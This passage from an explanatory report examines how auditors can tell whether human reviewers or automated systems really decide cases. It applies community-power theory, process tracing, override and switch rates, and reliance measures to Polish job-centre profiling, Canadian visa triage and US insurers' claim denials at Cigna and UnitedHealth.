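Under these rules, the board could have held school spending down. To show that it did, someone would have to find proposals that school officials wanted to make but didn't because they knew they would not get the money. Such evidence is hard to get, and critics of Dahl sometimes treated the board's opportunity to limit spending as proof that it had done so.

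An AI system that filters cases can have the same effect as the board. Suppose the benefits system, besides recommending 2,000 refusals, closes 3,000 applications a year as incomplete before any officer sees them. Even a perfect trace of the officers' decisions would leave those applicants out. But the filter is easier to audit than a New Haven budget meeting, because the closed applications still exist and an auditor can sample them. Suppose experienced officers reopen 200 at random and find 30 that they would have granted. That is 15 percent, or about 450 people a year, far more than the officers' 40 reversals. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between 300 and 600. If the filter works earlier, such as by discouraging people from finishing the online form, the office may have no file to reopen, and the auditor has to look for the applicants elsewhere.

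In *Aseptic Neutrality*, a hostile critique, Petras (1970) objects to how Dahl chose his issues. Dahl chose issues that had a reputation for importance in New Haven, although he had criticised others for relying on reputations. Petras imagines a company worth $100 million that loses a dispute with a union over a five-cent raise. Both sides may consider the raise important, but the union's win hardly shows that it is more powerful than the company. An auditor who accepts the institution's own list of "key decisions" has the same problem.

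Steven Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that power can also shape what people want, so that no conflict arises and there is nothing to keep off the agenda. For example, an officer who has seen only the applications that passed the filter may come to think that nearly all claims with a late document are hopeless, because the few she sees are. She would then have no reason to ask for the others. A trace of her decisions would show that she agrees with the system, and she would sincerely confirm it if the auditor interviewed her.

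Contentment is weak evidence of manipulation. In one case from this debate, steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed there was no trade-off between clean air and jobs, when that trade-off was the central issue. Likewise, an officer may accept the filter because she has weighed it against her other work and prefers it. An auditor could show her a random batch of the closed applications and see whether she changes her mind. If she still approves of the filter, the charge that it formed her opinion by hiding the evidence becomes much weaker, though the system may have shaped her standards in other ways.

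Dahl's *Who Governs?* distinguishes direct influence, which the counts measure, from the indirect influence of voters whose reactions leaders try to predict. Dahl also acknowledged that leaders shape the preferences they respond to, and that direct evidence probably cannot separate the shaping from the responding. Yet he confidently rejected the idea of a hidden business elite, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at one. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a group can dominate without conspiring, or even knowing that it dominates, if nobody has ever seriously challenged it.

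### Domhoff's second look

Domhoff reexamined New Haven using local archives, new interviews and transcripts of Dahl's old ones, which Dahl let him use. He concluded that the downtown business community and Yale had backed urban renewal earlier and more strongly than anyone else, and that Lee mostly carried out what they wanted.

Part of the disagreement comes from when each account begins. Dahl started his research in 1957, when the mayor and his staff controlled almost all of the programme. Domhoff's account starts in the early 1940s. In 1944 Douglas Orr, an architect whose clients included Yale and the telephone company, recommended removing the ordinary housing from the Oak Street area and dividing the land among downtown business, new highways, medical offices, and homes for professionals and graduate students. Domhoff reports that the first renewal project, ten years later, followed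 these recommendations exactly. Dahl attributed the delay partly to a lack of willing officials, which ended with Lee. In Domhoff's view, the city was waiting for, among other things, the route of a new turnpike, a state court ruling and a change in federal law in 1954.

Dahl and Domhoff also weighed the same interviews differently. Harold Grabino, who worked for the city's Redevelopment Agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing happened without the approval of the First New Haven National Bank. The assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter, and Dahl's team gave the remark little weight. Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that federal rules required a firm bid from a private buyer, and that the Oak Street project would have failed without Yale's bid. Domhoff calls this a "smoking gun" in Dahl's own data.

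Griswold's account does seem to refute the view that Yale was marginal to renewal. He might have exaggerated his university's importance, but he could point to public statements by the mayor, and anyone could check the federal rule. His account shows that Yale could have stopped the project, but it is much weaker evidence that Yale directed the programme. Domhoff grants that Lee and his aides did essential work that business leaders could not manage. Dahl probably exaggerated the mayor's independence, but a shared interest in the same land is not enough to prove Domhoff's view that the mayor was working for others.

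Bachrach and Baratz noticed that sociologists kept finding concentrated power in American cities while political scientists kept finding it dispersed, and they attributed the difference to the two groups' methods. Similarly, an auditor who traces decisions from the moment an AI recommendation appears on the reviewing officer's screen will tend to find that officers settle the cases, while one who starts with the meeting where someone chose the threshold may find that most were settled there. An institution that may choose its auditor's method or starting date therefore has some control over the result.

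### Four kinds of evidence

In *process tracing*, "smoking gun" has a more exact meaning than Domhoff gave it. Process tracing tests rival explanations of one case by comparing the evidence with what we would expect to find if each were true. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out four tests, which differ in how certain we would be to find a piece of evidence if an explanation were true, and how surprised we would be to find it if the explanation were false.

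Take one refusal that an officer confirmed, and two explanations: she really reviewed it, or she rubber-stamped it.

A *straw in the wind* test slightly favours one explanation but settles nothing. If colleagues describe the officer as careful, that counts a little towards a real review, but careful people sometimes do careless work. A *hoop test* is one that a true explanation must pass. If the officer reviewed the case, the log should show that she opened the file before confirming. If the log shows that she did not, a real review is almost ruled out. Opening the file proves little, though, because she could have done so without reading it.

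Passing a *smoking gun* test is strong evidence that the officer read the file, but failing it is only weak evidence that she didn't. Suppose she mentions in her written reasons that the applicant's lease ended in March, a fact that is in the file but not in the AI output. She almost certainly read the file. If she mentions no such fact, she may still have read everything and had nothing to add. A *doubly decisive* test would settle the question whether she passed or failed. An auditor might stop the officer without warning just after she confirms, with the screen off, and ask what in the file supported the applicant's case. If the AI output did not mention it, an officer who had reviewed the file could nearly always answer, while one who had not could only guess. Such tests are rare, and this one stops working once officers expect it.

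The table puts invented but plausible probabilities on these examples, starting from even odds that the review was real.

| Test and evidence | Chance of finding it after a real review | Chance after rubber-stamping | Probability of a real review if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: colleagues call her careful | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Hoop: the log shows she opened the file | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
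| Smoking gun: her reasons contain a fact absent from the AI output | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Doubly decisive: she can say what favoured the applicant | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

### Working one example through

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence after a real review ÷ chance of it after rubber-stamping)

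The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. For the fact about the lease, it is 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12. Starting from even odds, the new odds are 12 to 1, so the probability that the review was real is 12/13, or about 0.92. If her reasons had contained no such fact, the ratio would have been 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, and the probability would have fallen to about 0.30.

The result depends a good deal on the starting odds. If the auditor already had grounds to think that only one review in ten in this office was real, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the same fact would raise the probability to just 0.57. The result also depends on the 0.05, which an auditor could estimate by counting how often the reasons contain a fact from the file in approvals that nobody can have reviewed, such as batches of forty confirmed in the same minute.

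All of this assumes that the officer wrote the reasons. If a language model with access to the file drafts them, it can include the date of the lease whether or not anyone reads the draft. If such a fact then has, say, a 0.6 chance of appearing after either a real review or rubber-stamping, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the auditor is back at even odds. Partial use of the tool also weakens the evidence considerably. If 30 percent of rubber-stamped refusals have reasons drafted this way, the chance of finding a new fact after rubber-stamping rises from 0.05 to about 0.22 (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6). The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.8 and the probability of a real review to 0.74, but an auditor who did not know about the tool would still report 0.92.

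Some evidence would survive, such as a record that the officer phoned the landlord and learned something that was not in the file. But few honest reviews involve a phone call, so the absence of such a record would mean very little.

Even in the original test, an officer's mention of the lease shows only that she read the file. She may still have followed the machine's recommendation against her own judgement, out of automation bias or fear of a bad appraisal. To test for that, the auditor needs a different pair of explanations and different evidence, such as the officer's notes from before she saw the recommendation.

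### Three accounts of the same influence

Process tracing works on one case at a time and depends on what people happened to write down. Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren proposed a broader method in *Assessing Political Influence in Complex Decision-making* (1999). It suits settings such as treaty negotiations, where many organisations claim credit for the same clause. The researcher asks an actor what influence it had (ego-perception), asks the other participants what influence that actor had (alter-perception), and then checks both accounts against documents and the course of events (researcher's analysis). An actor gets credit only for an outcome it wanted and helped to bring about through its own intervention.

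Domhoff's evidence about Yale fits this pattern. Griswold described Yale's importance, and the mayor had said much the same in public. A researcher could use the federal rule about private bids to check both accounts.

Suppose an officer in the benefits office says that her complaints led the office to stop refusing people over late documents, while the developers say that a ministry circular did. If the developers changed the setting in March, citing her complaints, and the circular arrived in May, her account looks right. If the circular came first, the office may have made the change even without her complaints.

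The comparison is most useful when participants have conflicting reasons to exaggerate. Rival lobbyists, for example, will seldom give each other undeserved credit. When an officer reviews an AI system's output, the people involved mostly have reasons to say that the officer decides. She would like to think so, her employer may need her to decide for legal reasons, and the supplier would rather the customer be responsible. All three might therefore agree that she is in charge without having checked, so researchers have to rely mostly on their own analysis. It would help to interview someone with no stake in the answer, perhaps an adviser who represents applicants on appeal. However, none of these people is likely to know about cases that the system closed before anyone saw them.

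### Getting what one wanted

Researchers can also compare the outcome with what each participant wanted, without examining how influence worked. This approach is called *preference attainment*. Andreas Dür discussed it in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), alongside process tracing and methods that rely on reputation. It can detect influence that left no visible trace, including the anticipated veto, because it depends only on whether actors got what they wanted. It also works for thousands of decisions at once.

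Its weakness is that people often get what they want without doing anything. Orr's plan matched what New Haven built, but the match alone doesn't show that the city followed the plan, because anyone who looked at a map of valuable land beside a university and a hospital might have drawn something similar. The political philosopher Brian Barry (1980) defined *luck* as the chance of getting the outcome you want without trying, *success* as the chance of getting it if you try, and *decisiveness* as success minus luck.

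The matched and penalised offices show what this adds. Officers in the matched office want 1,960 of the 2,000 refusals to stand and reverse the other 40, so they get the result they want every time. If a machine confirmed every refusal, they would still get it in 1,960 cases. Their success is therefore 100 percent, their luck 98 percent and their decisiveness 2 percent. If officers in the penalised office agree with 1,600 refusals and believe the other 400 are wrong, but reverse only 40, they get the result they want in 1,640 cases, or 82 percent. Automatic confirmation would have given them that result in 80 percent of cases, so their decisiveness is also 2 percent. Their success is 18 points lower than the matched office's because they did not help 360 applicants they wanted to help.

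The system learned from the past decisions of the matched office's officers, so "luck" is not quite the right word for that office. To credit the officers with that earlier influence, an auditor would have to ask what a system trained on other people's decisions would have recommended.

The unread office has no score, because its officers did not want any particular result for files they never opened. If the auditor asked them afterwards, they would very likely say they had wanted whatever the record shows. The same doubt applies to every officer who states a preference after seeing the recommendation, because she may only be repeating it. Anyone using this method therefore has to get the officer's own view of the file before she sees the AI output.

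## Poland's profiling of the unemployed and what override rates show

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Counsellors could change a person's profile, and the software recorded each change. They changed very few profiles, although many disliked the system. Nobody recorded which profile counsellors would have chosen on their own, so the low override rate is weak evidence of who was deciding.

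### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Before the reform, Polish law gave priority to broad groups, defined by criteria such as age or time out of work. These groups covered about 90 percent of the unemployed, so staff could largely choose whom to help. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain that policymakers criticised this as arbitrary and presented the computer's assessment as objective. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, points out in *Poland* that the design was contradictory because the ministry wanted uniform decisions but left the final say to individual counsellors.

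The assessment had 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, using details such as the person's age, sex, education and missed appointments. For the other 16, the counsellor interviewed the person and ticked answers from fixed lists. The ministry advised counsellors to hide these lists so that people could not game the system. So when people were asked what they would do to improve their chances of finding work, they did not know that the options included moving house, commuting more than an hour and a half each way and working without a contract.

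The software converted the answers into points and added them up into two scores, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to work. It then compared the scores with fixed cut-offs and assigned a profile.

Profile I was for people with the best prospects. They could apply for a limited range of help, including grants to start a business. About two thirds of the unemployed were in profile II, which gave access to the widest range of services. Around 30 percent were in profile III, which was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. They could use only special programmes and outsourced services, which hardly any job centres offered. Nobody could appeal against a profile, and some people did not know they had one.

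### Why counsellors left the result alone

Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to 2015 ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. AlgorithmWatch reports just under 1 percent for the early period, and the rate seems to have stayed below 4 percent for as long as the system ran. Counsellors knew they could change a profile, since 49.3 percent of them had done so at least once.

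A counsellor who changed a profile had to take the time to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software displayed a highlighted reminder that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. Polish job centres therefore seem to have had features of both the penalised office and the unread office.

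Counsellors could also influence the profile without overriding it. The list of 22 reasons why someone found it hard to take up work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person who only lacked an address, and poor job-seeking skills for one whose problem was hygiene. Some staff made sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. In their later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska again found staff working around the system without openly correcting it.

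A counsellor who gets the profile she wants by choosing which answers to tick has no reason to change it afterwards, and the log records her as agreeing with the system. The override rate of 0.58 percent therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results, though nobody knows by how much. The unemployed person could not check this influence, because the counsellor did not show them what she had ticked.

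Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, give strong reasons to doubt that counsellors left the profiles alone because the profiles were right. They found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that the designers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. Officials had tuned the formula to put 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. In 2015 they changed the targets to 70 percent and 15 percent, which affected hundreds of thousands of people. Counsellors may still have agreed with the profiles, but their agreement would not be evidence that the system worked.

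In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to court, and on 6 June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the system used. The objection was procedural and did not depend on whether counsellors really made the decisions. The official note to the bill that abolished profiling, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, still stated that the counsellor took the final decision. Profiling ended in 2019, after five years, mainly because of the ruling and the poor evaluation, according to Flaszyńska (2020).

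### What an override rate can mean

People probably quote override rates so often because anyone with access to the log can calculate them. As the three benefits offices show, a low rate may reflect agreement, fear or neglect. Even agreement may only mean that most cases were easy enough for anyone to reach the same result.

High override rates are also hard to interpret. Suppose a system that recommends granting or refusing a benefit is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, and reviewers override it in 200. Even if they correct all 50 errors, they also turn 150 correct results into wrong ones. If the system had been wrong in 200 cases, the same number of overrides could have corrected every error without adding any.

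An average can also hide large differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many parts of Poland the computer's score effectively determined the result, while elsewhere it was one part of a broader assessment. Poland has almost 350 local job centres. If they were all the same size, and 300 never changed a profile while 50 changed 4 percent of theirs, the national rate would be 0.57 percent.

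Override rates are even harder to compare between countries. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The audit group Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic score in about 95 percent of cases, though the interior ministry has since introduced a second version, so the figure may be out of date. An override rate of 5 percent is more than eight times the Polish one, but showing that Spanish officers were more independent than Polish counsellors would require knowing how often each group disagreed with its system.

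### The unaided decision and the switch rate

To find out, we need the reviewer's *unaided decision*, which she makes without seeing the AI output. The *switch rate* is how often she ends up following the AI in cases where her unaided decision differs from the AI's.

Suppose that Polish counsellors, working alone, would have disagreed with the system in 15 percent of cases (an invented figure) and that they overrode it in 0.6 percent. Assume also that they overrode it only where they would have disagreed. In 1,000 cases they would have had 150 disagreements and made 6 overrides, so they followed the system in the other 144:

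switch rate = (disagreements − overrides) ÷ disagreements = (150 − 6) ÷ 150 = 96%

On these figures, counsellors deferred to the system in 96 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it. The true figure is higher if some overrides did not reflect the counsellor's own disagreement. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a decision to meet the unemployed person's expectations. If two of the six overrides were made for this reason, and the counsellor would otherwise have chosen the same profile as the system, then counsellors acted on only four of their 150 disagreements and the switch rate was 97 percent.

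The table shows how much depends on the unaided decisions.

| Share of cases where reviewers alone would disagree | Switch rate if they override 0.6% | Switch rate if they override 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | Impossible under the assumption |
| 5% | 88% | 0% |
| 15% | 96% | 67% |
| 30% | 98% | 83% |

If Polish counsellors would have disagreed with 1 percent of profiles and Spanish officers with 30 percent of risk scores, the Spanish officers went along with their system in a much larger share of those cases, even though they overrode it more often overall.

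The switch rate also distinguishes two of the benefits offices that share an override rate of 2 percent. Officers in the matched office disagree with 40 refusals and reverse all of them, so their switch rate is zero. Officers in the penalised office disagree with 400 and reverse 40, so their switch rate is 90 percent. Officers in the unread office have no opinion of the files, so an auditor would have to ask them to decide a sample to measure their switch rate.

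In principle, unaided decisions are easy to collect. A Polish counsellor could have written down a profile at the end of the interview, before the software calculated one. But recording her own answer first might make her think harder than usual, or make her reluctant to change it afterwards. An experiment that hides the recommendation in randomly chosen cases avoids the problem of reluctance.

A reviewer's unaided decisions may also change as she uses the system. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They used two versions of the AI, one of them trained on data with too many dengue cases. That version made it harder for people to rely on the AI only when they should.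 The researchers also noticed that repeated use could influence people's first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice on the case. A counsellor who has used the system for five years might therefore have a low switch rate because her own first answers have come to match its advice. Staff who have never used it would be a better baseline, if the auditor can find any with similar experience.

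Even an accurate switch rate doesn't explain why reviewers switch. The AI's recommendation may have persuaded them, or they may have kept their opinion and decided that overriding was not worth the trouble. An auditor could tell these apart by asking for a confidential opinion after the reviewer has seen the recommendation. Suppose counsellors now say they agree with the system in 50 of the 144 cases where they followed it. In the other 94, they confirmed a profile they still thought was wrong. Better training might help with the first group if automation bias explains those cases, but the office would need to change its rules or workload to address the second.

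### Canada's officers, who see no recommendation

Canada has tried to avoid the problem by showing officers no recommendation. Its immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's published assessment of the system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment states that the system can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Officers also check whether the applicants it finds eligible are admissible to Canada. They do not see the system's analysis or its sorting rules.

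The system never recommends refusal, so an override rate for refusals would be meaningless. Officers also decide complex files almost unaided. This seems a real improvement on the Polish design, at least on paper. But Das and colleagues did not observe officers at work, and they note that the assessment gives little detail on how the sorting affects outcomes.

The sorting could still influence refusals. An officer who knows that the system clears simple applications might be suspicious of every file she receives for an eligibility decision. The department could test this by sending her some files that the system would have cleared, without telling her which, and counting how many she refuses.

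Since 2018 the department has also used a separate tool called Chinook, which condenses application files so that officers can decide faster. The department says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers complained that officers relied on its summaries instead of reading the full applications, and that the refusals were generic. If the lawyers are right, the summaries have some control over decisions through agenda-setting, even though they recommend nothing.

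### When following the machine is justified

A high switch rate may be good for the people affected. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the reviewer, she should usually follow it. Researchers therefore separate justified from unjustified switching, using cases with a known correct answer. Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme from Max Schemmer and colleagues, which has two measures:

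- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switches to the AI's answer
- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she keeps her own answer

Both should ideally be 100 percent. The scheme leaves out cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases cannot show whether she relied on the AI.

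If each of the 150 disagreements has a correct answer, the system might be right in 100 and the counsellor in 50. If she keeps her own answer in six of those 50 and switches in the other 144 cases, her relative AI reliance is 100 percent and her relative self-reliance is 12 percent. Switching corrects 100 of her mistakes and introduces 44 of the system's, so the results improve overall. If the system had been right in only 10 of the 150 cases, the same behaviour, with the same switch rate of 96 percent, would have corrected 10 mistakes and introduced 134.

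These measures also help show whether the reviewer exercises any judgement of her own. In the first version, she switches in 100 percent of cases where the system is right and 88 percent where it is wrong. The 12-point gap suggests that she can distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. Without a gap, her switching would be unrelated to whether the system was right, however good the results.

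When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far the reviewer moves. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

For example, a counsellor thinks someone will need ten months to find work, the system's estimate is four, and she settles on six. She has moved four of a possible six months towards the system's estimate, so the weight is 0.67. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. An average can mislead here too, since an office average of 0.5 could come from staff who all compromise or from an office where half always adopt the advice and half always ignore it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

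### What the 2026 review found

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should, and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen studies measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, and eight used the "switch fraction", another name for the switch rate. The review's appendix gives the formula for weight of advice upside down, apparently by mistake, so calculating it for a reviewer who ignored the advice would mean dividing by zero.

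The choice of measure can change whether a reviewer is judged to rely too much on AI. Suppose a counsellor makes a mistake on her own, the AI makes the same one, and she keeps her answer. The older approach, which ten of the studies used, counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer's scheme does not count it at all. An institution whose staff and software tend to make the same mistakes could therefore look much worse in a study that uses the older approach. Schemmer's scheme seems better for finding out who decides, because the counsellor would have made the same mistake without the AI.

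Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for a decision both before and after the advice, so researchers have largely accepted that they need an unaided decision. The participants are a bigger problem, because twenty studies used laypeople or crowd workers, who had no supervisor to fear and no queue of 234 unemployed clients. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The experiments can measure how persuasive a recommendation is, but not how many Polish counsellors confirmed profiles they still thought were wrong.

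The better measures are also hard to apply outside the laboratory. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that overreliance is a behaviour rather than an attitude. Asking staff whether they trust a system therefore cannot replace observing their decisions. But to call a decision overreliance, we have to know that the AI was wrong. In Poland, no one could look up an unemployed person's true profile, and the ministry had set the proportions in advance. An auditor could have calculated the counsellors' switch rate by collecting their unaided decisions. To judge whether the switches were justified, she would first have needed an independent standard for who should get help.

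## Health insurers' claim denials and what review times show

To measure a switch rate, an auditor needs the reviewers' cooperation, because she has to get their opinions before they see the AI output. She can calculate review times without their help, because most case-handling software records when a user opens a file and when they submit a decision. In the best-known example, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied.

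### How Cigna's doctors refused claims

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica described how Cigna handled this step, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna's process, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), is simpler than most of what people now call AI. Cigna staff listed tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which the company would pay for each one.

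After a patient has a test, the provider sends Cigna a claim with a procedure code and a diagnosis code, and software compares the two codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically, one of the reporters told the Oregon broadcaster OPB. If they don't, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a doctor, who signs refusals electronically in batches. The patient then gets a letter, signed by the doctor, stating that the test was not medically necessary. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

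Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way. At 1.2 seconds each, these reviews took all the doctors together about 100 hours. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report how many flagged claims the doctors released for payment, so outsiders cannot calculate even an override rate.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, was deficient. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor made the wrong decision despite presumably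 spending more than a second on the case.

Cigna had a financial reason to keep the reviews short. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, screened by a nurse and then reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million a year, more than the expected savings. When Cigna added the test, its officials in effect decided those claims before any doctor had signed anything.

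### Cigna's reply and the capacity check

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no one was denied care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna added that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It also said the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the patients' case even if it were accurate.

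We can test part of this without knowing how long any review took. A *capacity check* multiplies the number of cases by the minutes each one needs and compares the result with the hours staff had available. January and February 2022 had 41 weekdays, or 328 hours for someone working eight hours a day. The table applies this check to three Cigna doctors whose totals for those two months ProPublica published. It assumes that they took no breaks or holidays and did no other work, and that reading a patient's file takes five minutes.

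| Doctor | Claims refused in two months | Most time available per claim | Full-time doctors needed to read every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one who refused van Terheyden's claim | 121,000 | 10 seconds | 31 |
| A second doctor | 80,000 | 15 seconds | 20 |
| A third doctor | 63,000 | 19 seconds | 16 |

Cigna could therefore be right that the true average was longer than 1.2 seconds, but the first doctor could not have averaged much more than ten seconds per file unless she worked very long days. Five minutes may be too long for a small claim, but even at one minute per file, her share would have required six doctors. This check depends on the counts, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

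Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes with a policy, as Cigna says its doctors do, but it is not enough to read a patient's records. The software had already compared the codes. A doctor who repeats the comparison might catch a software error, but she would not notice a patient whose history makes him an exception to the list.

### UnitedHealth and the pressure to follow a prediction

Review times would probably not reveal the problem at issue in the dispute over UnitedHealth, another American insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages rehabilitation after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older people. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with earlier patients. The insurer covered about 19 days in a facility for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old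 with a broken leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His family and others sued in 2023.

*Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives UnitedHealth's account of how it reviews stays. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by the memorandum's examples, work with patients and facilities. They can approve further days, but only the company's roughly 122 medical directors, who are physicians, can refuse coverage. Coordinators refer a case to a medical director when they cannot tell whether a stay is still necessary. They use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help set review dates. UnitedHealth denies that anyone uses it to refuse care.

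The patients' lawyers allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from the prediction. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. On a 19-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours, though individual stays could vary more if the target applied to the average across many patients.

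If the allegation is true, naviHealth resembles the penalised office, where officers read every file but are afraid to act on what they read. A coordinator might spend an hour with a patient, conclude that he needs another week, and refer the case to a doctor because approving the week herself would count against her. The log would show a careful review. The doctor might then judge the case independently, but it would have reached someone with the power to refuse because the coordinator was under pressure. Even by UnitedHealth's account, the prediction helps determine when staff consider whether to end coverage, which is a form of agenda-setting.

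The plaintiffs also cite a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. This is weaker evidence about nH Predict than it looks, because when UnitedHealth began using naviHealth in July 2019, it got naviHealth's coordinators, doctors and procedures along with the prediction tool. Any of these could have raised the rate.

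Comparing refusals across types of facility could help to separate them. naviHealth also manages stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. If refusals rose just as much there, the tool is probably not the main cause. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that documents about practices at those facilities were not relevant, so the plaintiffs may not get the documents they would need for this comparison.

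A high reversal rate on appeal does not show how many of all refusals were wrong. The complaint alleges, in Potter's summary, that about 90 percent of appealed refusals were overturned and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the error rate among all refusals could be far below 90 percent. It could also be high, since many people who are ill or in debt do not appeal. An auditor could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

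### The lawsuits and the rules in late 2026

Neither lawsuit has yet established who decided these claims. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed most of the legal claims in February 2025 but allowed those based on the insurance contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The March 2026 order gives the plaintiffs much of what they would need to test the allegation of pressure. UnitedHealth must hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care, as well as documents from its internal AI review board. It does not have to hand over the tool's source code or data. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and sets 6 December 2027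 as the date by which it should be ready for trial.

The Cigna case is at a similar stage. Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law survive. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and its employees were giving depositions, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their class action brief on 29 October, with the remaining motions due in May 2027. Both insurers have given documents to the opposing lawyers, but most of the publicly known internal evidence, including Cigna's scorecards and naviHealth's target, still comes from journalists.

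The Cigna case also shows how little a patient can learn from a signed letter. The judge dismissed three of the original plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he accepted Cigna's argument that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. If people who sued over PxDx could not establish that it had handled their claims, few other patients are likely to know whether it handled theirs.

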